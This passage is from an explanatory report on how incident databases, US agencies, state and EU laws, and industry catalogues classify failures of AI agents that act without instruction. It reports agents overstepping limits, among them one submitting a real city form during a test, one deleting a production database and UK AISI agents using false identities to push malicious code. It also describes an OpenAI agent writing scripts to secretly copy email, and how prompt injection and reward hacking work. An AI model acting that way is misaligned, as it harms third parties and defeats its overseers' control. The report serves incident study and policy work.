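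GMF's labels are open, so an annotator could create a new one, such as "unrequested action", which helps when a new kind of failure appears. But if the next annotator calls the same thing "scope violation", a search for one label will miss incidents filed under the other until somebody merges the labels. Searching for similar incidents also helps less with the first failure of its kind. An annotator who finds no earlier cases of web-browsing agents may turn to chatbots, the nearest common goal in the database, and borrow causes that have little to do with taking actions on a website.

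### Who acted, and whether anyone expected the outcome

The MIT taxonomies started as a way to organise predictions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected AI risks from other publications and classified them in two ways. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model now applies both classifications to the AIID's incidents and stores a short justification for each label.

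The causal taxonomy has three fields. Entity is "AI" if a decision or action by an AI system caused the risk, and "human" if a person's did. Intent is "intentional" if the risk is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and "unintentional" if it is "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each field can also be "other".

The stray form most naturally fits the labels "AI" and "unintentional", but each of the three fields requires a judgement that could put an emergent failure in a different category.

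Entity is hard to classify because people contributed too, since someone at the firm left the original links in the footer. In the 2026 version, "other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI rather than from either alone, which would suit many emergent failures. It also covers risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified, so it is partly a catch-all. The definition in the AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy does not mention interaction, and only 8 of the 988 incidents there (0.8%) are labelled "other", compared with 21% of the risks in Slattery and colleagues' own collection.

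Whether a failure counts as intentional depends on whose goal the labeller considers. The firm wanted a harmless trial, so a false entry on the city's website was unexpected. But the agent's goal was to complete the form, and judged against that goal, the entry was expected. Reward hacking is even harder to classify, because a system that finds a shortcut to a high score has done what its training rewarded. The AIID's examples suggest that the developer's goal is what counts. Its intentional examples include an AI that someone programmed to deceive, and its unintentional ones include biases that a system inadvertently developed from incomplete data.

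Timing is ambiguous because the firm was testing an agent that it had built on another company's model. In the AIID, deployment means use by end users, not just developers, so a labeller could call the trial pre-deployment even though it harmed a real claimant. A labeller who considered only the model could choose post-deployment, because its supplier had already released it. Only 22 of the 988 incidents are pre-deployment. A search that excluded them could miss cases like those AI companies disclosed in 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation.

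The domain taxonomy has seven domains, and the last one, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", is the most relevant here. It has six subdomains:

- 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is for systems that act unethically or against what people want, above all the people who design or use them.
- 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", is for capabilities that increase a system's "potential to cause mass harm".
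- 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", is for systems that don't "perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions".
- 7.4, "Lack of transparency or interpretability", is for difficulty in "explaining the decision-making processes of AI systems".
- 7.5, "AI welfare and rights", is for the treatment of "potentially sentient AI entities".
- 7.6, "Multi-agent risks", is for "risks from multi-agent interactions", whether these come from the agents' incentives or from the structure of the system, which can lead to "cascading failures".

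The combination closest to "emergent" is "AI", "unintentional" and 7.1. The definition of 7.1 mentions reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Both are ways training can produce behaviour nobody specified. For failures that arise when several agents interact, 7.6 is closer.

The stray form could be classified under 7.1 or 7.3. The agent acted against the firm's goal of a harmless trial, which matches the definition of 7.1. But the title of 7.1 refers to an AI's "own goals", and this agent was working on the task the tester had given it. The agent also failed to behave reliably once conditions changed, which matches 7.3, although it completed the form well.

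Of the AIID's 261 incidents in the seventh domain, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". If each incident has one subdomain, only eight are in the others. Failures of capability may be much more common in the news. But a labeller in doubt can nearly always defend choosing 7.3, because any unwanted behaviour is unreliable in some sense.

The AIID's copy is also limited for emergent failures because its list of subdomains ends at 7.5, so a failure caused by interaction between agents has to be classified under another subdomain. CSET's question about whether one AI was interacting with another would identify some of these cases. CSET's guidance describes such interactions as very rare, and its examples are two chatbots in conversation and two autonomous vehicles in a crash.

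### Reporting forms and monitoring questions

The OECD designed its reporting framework for the people who submit incidents, so it could collect facts that newspapers never report. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* presents it as a common approach that countries can adopt while responding to incidents under their own policies. The OECD started with 88 criteria for describing an incident or an AI system, and reduced them to 29 based on relevance, frequency and feedback from policymakers and experts. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, and the connection between the AI system and the incident.

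The question about the connection is the closest to a question about cause. There would be a connection whether the agent strayed or a fraudster directed it, so the person reporting would need to explain the difference in the description. Other criteria cover technical details such as the system's tasks, inputs and outputs, which could show what the tester asked for and what the agent did. The OECD's definition of an AI system allows for different levels of autonomy and of adaptiveness after deployment, but a high level of autonomy would also not show whether anyone had instructed the behaviour.

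The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups news reports from the organisation's monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. These themes reflect the subject of the coverage, so a newspaper report that described the stray form as an intrusion into a city's computer system could be grouped with cyberattacks, even though nobody attacked anything.

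*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes SORT, a framework that starts from the question an analyst wants to answer. Each question has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The main example is how many conversations per calendar year involve a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

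SORT has no separate part for cause or autonomy, but an analyst can include either in the question. For web-browsing agents, the question could be, "Among tasks in which an agent can reach live websites, how many per year involve a change to a website that nobody told the agent to change?" The count then depends on the meaning of "nobody told the agent", and someone has to decide whether a vague instruction such as "finish the job" is an instruction to use any website that helps.

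Mengesha and colleagues also distinguish the amount of harm from exposure, which is the opportunity for harm. If reports of stray forms doubled while the number of agent tasks grew tenfold, each task would have become safer. Outsiders rarely know how many tasks agents do, so they might have to combine partial sources or ask experts for a range. If the range spans more than two orders of magnitude, Mengesha and colleagues advise the analyst to abstain.

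The self-harm example also shows why the number of records can be a poor measure of the number of failures. A search of the AIID for the self-harm question found two full matches in 2024 and twelve in 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 records each covered many conversations.

### Counting emergent failures with a query

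Because the AIID hosts several taxonomies, it can keep information that a single scheme would lose. For the stray form, CSET's fields would record the lost payment and the lack of oversight, GMF could record a possible technical cause, and the MIT fields would record that an AI's action had an unexpected result. No group has to persuade the others to change their definitions. Anyone who finds all three inadequate can propose another taxonomy, as McGregor invited readers to do in 2021.

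Problems appear when someone tries to combine the taxonomies. CSET developed and applied its taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, so a search filtered by CSET's autonomy level will leave out incidents that CSET never labelled, including most or all of those involving recent agents. No one is responsible for making the taxonomies compatible. If all three lack a field for uninstructed behaviour, none of the contributors has made a mistake, and the field will be missing until someone volunteers to add it.

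An analyst who wants a count today would therefore do best to rely on the MIT labels, which cover far more incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository has an online tracker of AIID incidents in which users can combine filters for domain, entity, intent and timing. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* also mentions a separate national-security view that classifies threats by novelty, imminence and autonomy, but a threat can be novel and autonomous without being emergent. A reasonable first query would be:

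- Entity is "AI"
- Intent is "unintentional"
- Subdomain is 7.1 or 7.3
- Timing has any value

The table applies this query to six kinds of case, using the AIID's version of the taxonomy. The subdomains are based on plausible readings of the definitions, and another labeller might choose differently.

| Case | Emergent? | Likely subdomain | Does the query find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stray form | Yes | 7.1 or 7.3 | Yes |
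| A self-driving car misses a stop sign | No, an ordinary malfunction | 7.3 | Yes, wrongly |
| A chatbot agrees with a user's delusions because training favoured agreement | Yes | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | No |
| A system finds a shortcut to a high score | Yes | 7.1 | Only if the labeller considers it unintentional |
| Two shops' pricing agents settle on high prices without instructions | Yes | None (7.6 is missing) | Depends on the substitute |
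| A criminal commits fraud with a cloned voice | No | 4.3, fraud and scams | No, correctly |

The query returns some incidents it should exclude and misses others it should include. Adding 5.1 would include the chatbot incident, but also cases where people relied too heavily on a system that behaved as its designers intended. Removing 7.3 would exclude the car incident, but it would also exclude the stray form if the labeller had put it under 7.3.

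A person therefore has to read the results and keep only those that meet the definition of an emergent failure. This is feasible at the AIID's present size because the query can return at most 261 incidents on the counts above. Pittaras and McGregor needed about three to five minutes to annotate an incident when suitable labels already existed. At that speed, reading all 261 would take 13 to 22 hours. Judging whether a part was defective would probably take longer.

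The choice of filters can affect the count more than how the reports are read. Without 7.3, the query would return at most eight incidents instead of 261. A published count of emergent failures would be hard to interpret without the filters and the reading rule used to produce it.

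## How do governments define incidents in which an AI agent acts without instruction?

In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition that depends on whether anyone directed the agent to act. It is written for organisations in the same position as the firm in the stray form case, which can check what the tester told the agent because it has the prompt and the logs. An outsider who labels the incident from news reports can only guess what the tester said.

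The agencies are NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, is voluntary. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI in general. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

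The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA particularly had in mind agents that run with "reduced safeguards" before release. Companies that deploy such agents may also use the practices.

The definition of an "SI control incident", as National Law Review gives it, contains five conditions:

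- One or more AI agents take the actions.
- The actions are significant.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
- They compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed.
- Those limits define the intended scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

The five conditions don't include harm, so the stray form probably meets them all whether the claimant lost a month's payment or the city clerk deleted the false entry in time.

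### Agents and significant actions

Restricting the definition to agents excludes many emergent failures. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions is only replying, so its reply would be hard to classify as a control incident.

The phrase "one or more" allows an investigator to treat the actions of a group of agents as a single incident. This works better when the agents all belong to one operator. If two shops' pricing agents settle on high prices, each agent may have stayed within the limits its own shop set. Customers pay too much, but this is not a control incident unless at least one of the shops had a rule against collusion, even an implicit one.

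The definition sets no threshold for "significant". Submitting a false change of bank account would clearly be significant, while leaving the test site to open the city's page of office hours would not. Operators will have to decide the cases in between themselves. The agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity, which could help, but two companies with different scales would still report different numbers of incidents.

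### What counts as an instruction

The most disputed condition is "uninstructed", largely because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an order. Suppose a fraudster had hidden a line in the city's page, and so in the firm's copy, telling any AI system to submit the form on the real website. The agent would obey, and the city would receive the same false entry as before. The agencies' definition excludes this action because an adversarial source directed it, which makes it instructed. The agencies treat a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model, in the same way.

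One argument for the exclusion is that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result is similar, a point made in *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. After a prompt injection, the firm should find out who planted the text and warn others whose agents might read it. If nobody planted anything, the firm has to work out why its agent treated a live website as part of the test. The exclusion also keeps the count of control incidents from rising just because attacks have become more frequent.

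Criticism has come from security vendors. In the TechRadar piece, Mitiga's chief operating officer calls the exclusion a blind spot. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a more practical objection from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which specialises in identity security. According to the article, the distinction is hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when the incident happens. Investigators do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so the article argues that they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. That conclusion suits BeyondTrust's business, but someone does have to respond before anyone knows the cause.

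Part of the answer is that "uninstructed" refers to what others told the agent, not what it intended. A firm can search the prompt and every page the agent read for a planted order. The agencies ask operators to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool use and reasoning traces. They also want the key facts verified by people and cross-checked by models from a different family.

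This search can confirm an injection much more easily than rule one out. The planted text may have disappeared from a live website by the time anyone looks, and a backdoor may leave no text at all. A firm that finds nothing should therefore treat "uninstructed" as a provisional answer. Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Japan AISI warns that existing frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-61 do not adequately address "unobservable decision rationales", and that an organisation may fail to grasp how far an incident reaches and suspend far more than necessary.

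Some events are partly instructed. Suppose the hidden line only asks the agent to email a copy of the form to the fraudster. The agent has no email account, so it finds a tester's password in a file and logs in with that. The fraudster asked for the email, but nobody told the agent to use the password. Since the definition applies to actions, an investigator could call the login a control incident and the email an attack. She could also treat the injection as the primary cause and leave the whole event with the security team. A database that allows only one label per event would leave out either the attack or the control incident.

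An agent may also follow text that nobody planted with hostile intent. The city's page might include the instruction "complete all sections and submit today". The city is neither the firm's operator nor an adversary, so on a plain reading of the definition, an agent that follows it is acting without instruction. The same gap appears when a customer, who isn't the operator and may mean no harm, asks a deployed agent for something its operator has forbidden. This matters little in training, where the operator usually sets the task, but it would matter more if companies adopted the definition for their products.

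Lebanon24 also reports that OpenAI researchers attributed their agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 to training that had rewarded such behaviour. If a reward counted as an instruction, hardly anything a trained agent does would be uninstructed, which is presumably not what the agencies meant. Yet they do count a backdoor as an instruction, and a backdoor also comes from training or tampering. The difference seems to be that somebody wanted the backdoored behaviour, so an investigator who has traced an action to the model's training still has to find out what the trainers were trying to achieve.

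### Explicit and implicit limits

The firm never told its agent to stay on the copy of the website. But the definition also covers implicit limits, and it is reasonable to say that running the trial on a copy implied one.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that no agent escaped the sandbox, the isolated test environment. The agent that used false identities therefore exceeded an implicit limit rather than breaking a barrier, because its permission to use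 the internet did not include permission to deceive people.

Eurasia Review's piece gives a simpler example of the same difference between access and authority: a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order, even if its account can do both. Similarly, the PocketOS agent that deleted a production database had blanket permission to run deletion commands, but that doesn't establish that it had the authority to delete the database. If the deletion was plainly outside a routine task, the event fits the definition of a control incident.

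"Implicit" is almost as broad as "omission in the specification", which fits nearly anything a general-purpose agent might do wrong. An operator can claim that any action it regrets broke an implicit limit, or deny that the limit existed if it would rather not report the action. The agencies' advice on detection reduces this problem, since they ask operators to define each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action. An investigator can then compare the action with a definition written before it happened.

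An event can count as a control incident even if a defective part contributed to it. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, along with unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. If an agent leaves a test through a network port that someone forgot to close, that can be a control incident even though closing the port would have prevented it. Whether the failure is also emergent depends on whether the open port is enough to explain it.

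Other emergent failures fall outside the definition because they happen within the assigned task. Suppose a company asks an agent to shortlist job applicants, and the agent has learned from past hiring decisions to prefer younger people. Nobody told it to discriminate, but it did its assigned task in the intended place and hid nothing from its supervisors. The company could argue that its equal-opportunities policy was an implicit limit on the task. Unless that argument succeeds, the agent has done its job badly and unlawfully but has not compromised a limit on its scope or on human oversight.

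The category is also broad enough to include very different failures. Mondaq's commentary compares the UK AISI case with disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the three arose from different control failures and that "conflating them will lead to the wrong remediation". All three could plausibly be classified as control incidents, but this would only identify that an agent exceeded its authority. An investigator would still have to establish what let it do so.

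### Near misses

An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The relevant risk is that the agent breaches its limits, not that it causes harm. When the city clerk catches the false entry, the AI Incident Database would record near harm and the OECD would record a hazard. Under the US definition, the event is already a full incident because the agent has left the test and submitted the form. It would have been a near miss if the firm's browser had blocked the agent's attempt to open the live page.

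It can be hard to say when an incident begins. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, was reset. It never ran the scripts and sent no email. "Near miss" seems the best label, since running the scripts would have been the significant action. However, someone could reasonably argue that writing a tool to spy on its operator's email was already significant.

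OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to make its models resist prompt injections, but said it was uncertain. This uncertainty would delay any classification by technical cause, but it need not delay the near-miss label as long as OpenAI is satisfied that nobody directed the agent to write the scripts.

Organisations can compare near misses only if they record the same facts about them. Eurasia Review's piece proposes a portable record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what effects followed. An operator could complete most of these fields before anyone agrees on why the agent acted. The piece presents the lack of such a record as a gap in the present arrangements, because a developer, a foreign evaluator and a cloud provider may all share a system but have no common account of how it failed.

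### The AI system as target and as source

National Law Review contrasts the new definition of a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. It notes that the two can overlap when an agent compromises somebody else's system.

The stray form is such an overlap, because the city can record a cybersecurity incident while the firm has a control incident, its agent having acted outside the test. Both labels are correct, and an archive should be able to link them. Otherwise, someone counting all incidents would count the event twice, and someone counting control incidents from the city's records would miss it. In the case of the fraudster's hidden text, the firm's agent would be first a target and then a source, but the event still wouldn't be a control incident.

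US officials had mostly treated AI as a target before this. According to SecurityWeek, an earlier CISA exercise covered incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. The disruption also had to be serious enough to require intervention. The agent that submitted the stray form was working normally and nobody had tampered with it, so the firm would have had nothing to report under that definition.

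When NIST announced a workshop on AI incident management, held on 14 May 2026, it described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". The workshop had one session on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction, and participants split into separate groups to discuss how to respond to each. In a presentation there, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) pointed out that AI can play several roles in an incident. As a victim or target, it fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. It can also be a deceiver, used by an attacker to make phishing messages more convincing or by a defender to set a trap. An agent that acts without instruction does not fit any of these roles comfortably, since it is neither under attack nor deceiving anyone on another person's behalf.

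NIST published the workshop's findings in November 2026 as Internal Report 8621. More than 400 participants discussed the difficulty of reproducing AI incidents and the need for consistent terms to classify them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The report warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

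NIST is considering whether to divide SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, MeriTalk reports. The proposal would give failures without an attacker a place in the government's main guidance, but Part B would group them with deliberate misuse. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write fraudulent letters and an agent's straying onto a city's website would both fall under Part B, although the criminal's victims and the firm running the agent need different help. Prompt injection would fall partly under each part, because it is an attack on an AI system that leads to an unintended action.

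TechRadar's writer objects that this work largely overlooks the organisations affected by these incidents. He says about half of the cases that AI companies disclosed in 2026 reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His company, Mitiga, sells security services to potential victims, so he has a commercial reason to make this argument. The agencies' reporting practices do give outsiders some help. Under them, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if that party was not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with its incident responders.

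The outsider still depends on the operator for the facts needed to classify the incident. The city's logs would show a completed form and perhaps an unfamiliar address, but not what the tester had asked the agent to do. TechRadar's writer says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. During a delay like that, the city could only record an intrusion by an unknown party, and it might never correct the record.

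The agencies ask operators who report voluntarily to the government to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, and not only on the systems it compromised. Operators would send these reports to NIST's centre for AI standards and the NSA's AI security centre, after any report that the law requires. The agencies also ask operators to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. If companies follow this advice, the government will receive the information that news-based databases lack. National Law Review expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, which would give companies a reason to use them even without a legal duty.

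### What companies must report by law

Binding laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. There are four kinds:

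- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

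SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and writers use the phrase differently. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, apply it when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence, the practical test is whether accountable people can still prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions in the time available. Neither requires proof that the system intended to defy anyone.

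Even if the stray form had injured someone, it would be a doubtful case of loss of control, because the tester could have stopped the agent at any time, although she didn't notice it leaving the copy. The stray form is still a control incident under the agencies' definition.

The deception clause requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk, but nobody has to have been hurt. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. An agent that falsified its activity log to hide an attempt to copy its own weights might qualify. The stray agent deceived nobody, so the clause would not cover it. Unlike the US agencies' definition, the clause applies whether or not anyone told the model to deceive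 its developer, so it could cover a successful prompt injection.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. In the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, safety incidents included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". This wording resembles "uninstructed", although it refers to users rather than operators. To count, the event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act's definition close to California's, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

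The EU's AI Act requires an outcome as well. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers any incident that causes serious enough harm, whether it results from an emergent failure, an ordinary bug or an attack. Losing a month's benefit might not qualify as serious harm to property, however much it matters to the claimant. If the clerk caught the entry in time, there would probably be nothing to report.

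Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is not one of those requirements, but it can have little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. Even then, a general-purpose agent that fills in web forms may not be high-risk. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice for those providers counts among these incidents serious cybersecurity breaches in which a model copies its own weights out of the provider's systems. Few other reporting triggers can apply before anyone outside the provider has been harmed.

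The table applies the main definitions to a version of the stray form example in which the clerk deletes the entry and nobody loses anything. The firm is assumed to be the kind of company each law covers.

| Definition | Harm required | Could it include an action that an attacker directed? | The harmless stray form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control incident | None | No | Yes, but reporting is voluntary |
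| California, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Possibly | No |
| California, deception of the developer | None, but a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| EU serious incident | One of the four serious outcomes | Yes | Probably not |

According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would also require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. A rule limited to security incidents could miss an agent that exceeded its task without compromising a computer system, for example by placing an unapproved order.

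Another criticism of the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73, published in September 2025, is that they assume one system and one event. Suppose the city had its own AI agent for checking new bank details, and that agent approved the false entry because the claimant number was valid. Each provider could truthfully say that its system had worked as designed. Both might still have to report, because the Act covers harm that follows "indirectly", but a provider's duty under Article 73 starts when it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The firm would have one agent's logs and the city's supplier would have the other's, and neither might realise that the two agents had been involved in the same event.

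## How do industry and research catalogues classify failures of AI agents?

Engineers who build and test AI agents keep lists of what can go wrong, and several cover failures between agents, which the legal definitions barely consider. Most of these lists are catalogues of failure modes, or ways a system can fail. A catalogue may include failure modes that nobody has seen yet, whereas an incident taxonomy starts from reported events.

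A catalogue of failure modes can serve as an incident taxonomy if annotators use its entries as labels, checking which modes the evidence in each incident record supports. A mode with no matching records may be rare, unreported or purely theoretical. Annotators may also find records that fit none of the modes, which suggests a gap in the catalogue.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) in April 2025. The team catalogued failures from its own tests, asked other groups in the company to review the list, and interviewed outside practitioners who build agents, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). It also considered "envisaged future" systems, so some of the failure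 modes rest on expert judgement about what could happen.

The 27 failure modes are classified as security or safety, and as novel or existing. Security modes compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety modes typically harm users or society. Novel modes are unique to agents, while existing modes also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
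|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as an agent putting its objective before people's safety | 6 modes, such as agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7 modes, such as misinterpretation of instructions | 10 modes, such as excessive agency |

"Novel" here describes the kind of system in which a failure can occur, so a novel failure mode may already be common in the record and need not be emergent.

All six novel security modes involve an attacker. In agent impersonation, for example, an attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the system sends work to the impostor.

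Two of the four novel safety modes come much closer to emergent failure. For one, Bryan and colleagues imagine an agent that adds entries to a database and, when storage runs low, deletes all the existing entries to make room. For the other, they imagine an agent that manages calendars around the world and favours staff in the United States because nobody set any priorities. The third mode covers harmful language in messages between agents that a user later reads. The fourth is an organisation's loss of knowledge about work it has handed to agents, which could happen even if the agents worked correctly.

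Some existing modes are also good matches. One is "excessive agency", in which an agent with too little direction takes actions beyond what anyone expected. In the example, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, fires the employee. Bryan and colleagues class this as a security mode, although their example has no attacker. An analyst who counted only the novel modes as emergent would include six kinds of attack and leave out the firing.

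The stray form probably fits "excessive agency". It also fits "insufficient isolation", in which an agent interacts with systems outside its intended scope. But "impact outside intended environment", from the whitepaper's separate list of the effects of failures, describes it most exactly. This category covers any effect beyond the boundaries that the agent's creator or user intended, with or without an attacker. An investigator could record that effect on the first day and choose the failure mode later.

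Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven failure modes after a year of red-team exercises against deployed agents. Six are attacks, such as hiding instructions in an image that an agent will read. In the seventh, an agent reveals details of its own design, which matters mainly because attackers can use them. The exercises confirmed some of the original predictions and disproved others, so the second version has a firmer basis than the first. But because red teams look for ways to attack a system, their exercises were likely to produce mostly entries about attacks. To find emergent failures, testers would also have to watch agents do ordinary tasks without interfering.

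In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 found that 95% involved no attacker (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). Those incidents predate today's agents, and attacks may well be more common now.

### OWASP's list and the Agent Incident Registry

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of security risks in web software, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Microsoft notes that two members of its red team, including the lead author of its taxonomy, served on an OWASP expert review board. So agreement between the OWASP list and Microsoft's taxonomy is weak evidence that either is right.

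Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, used OWASP's list to label real records. Their registry, AIR, contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates. A record needs three things:

- a source that the researchers could retrieve
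- a quotation from it that establishes the event or the vulnerability
- at least one mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority

They kept another 52 leads out of the registry because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

A real party suffered a consequence in 184 of the records (38%). Most of the others describe only something that could go wrong, so they are not incidents in the usual sense. In the EchoLeak case, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

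AIR applies OWASP's tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", when an agent "behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorized scope". The stray form would probably qualify. It might also get the code "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which AIR uses when an agent stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely. "Rogue Agents" also covers agents that an adversary operates, so a criminal's agent and the firm's stray one could get the same code.

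"Cascading Failures" is the entry closest to a failure of interaction. AIR applies it when a fault spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows. It would be an awkward label for two pricing agents that settle on high prices without either malfunctioning, because there is no original fault to spread.

Kumar and colleagues gave at least one code to each of the 451 records within the list's scope, and more than one to 350 of them. They marked the remaining 36 records as out of scope. Most of these were perception and planning failures in systems that don't use generative AI, so they were excluded because of the kind of system, not because the failures were new or strange.

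The 451 records do not show that OWASP's list covers every way an agent can fail. For 175 of them, the codes came only from the researchers' mapping rules, and Kumar and colleagues warn that complete coverage is not independent validation. The list also has no "other" entry for records that fit poorly. AIR does have a residual category in a separate field, for how each event began, and 113 of the 487 records are in it.

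AIR's fields are more useful than OWASP's codes for finding emergent failures. One field separates "safety failures", which no adversary triggered, from attacks, vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. AIR records 92 safety failures, and 87 of them had real consequences, which is almost half of all records that did. The safety failures include destructive commands and material that an agent published without being told to. The class also includes ordinary malfunctions, so it is broader than emergent failure.

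The field also shows a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents that each place an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. An agent could pass them all and still submit the stray form, because nobody had planted an instruction on the city's website.

These counts don't measure how often agents fail. They depend on who publishes, and the largest single group of sources comes from one independent research site. One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

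### Categories drawn from traces

Another way to build a catalogue is to observe agents at work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents share a task, for example with one writing a program and another checking it. With expert annotators, they analysed 150 execution traces, which record the agents' messages and actions step by step. They developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task.

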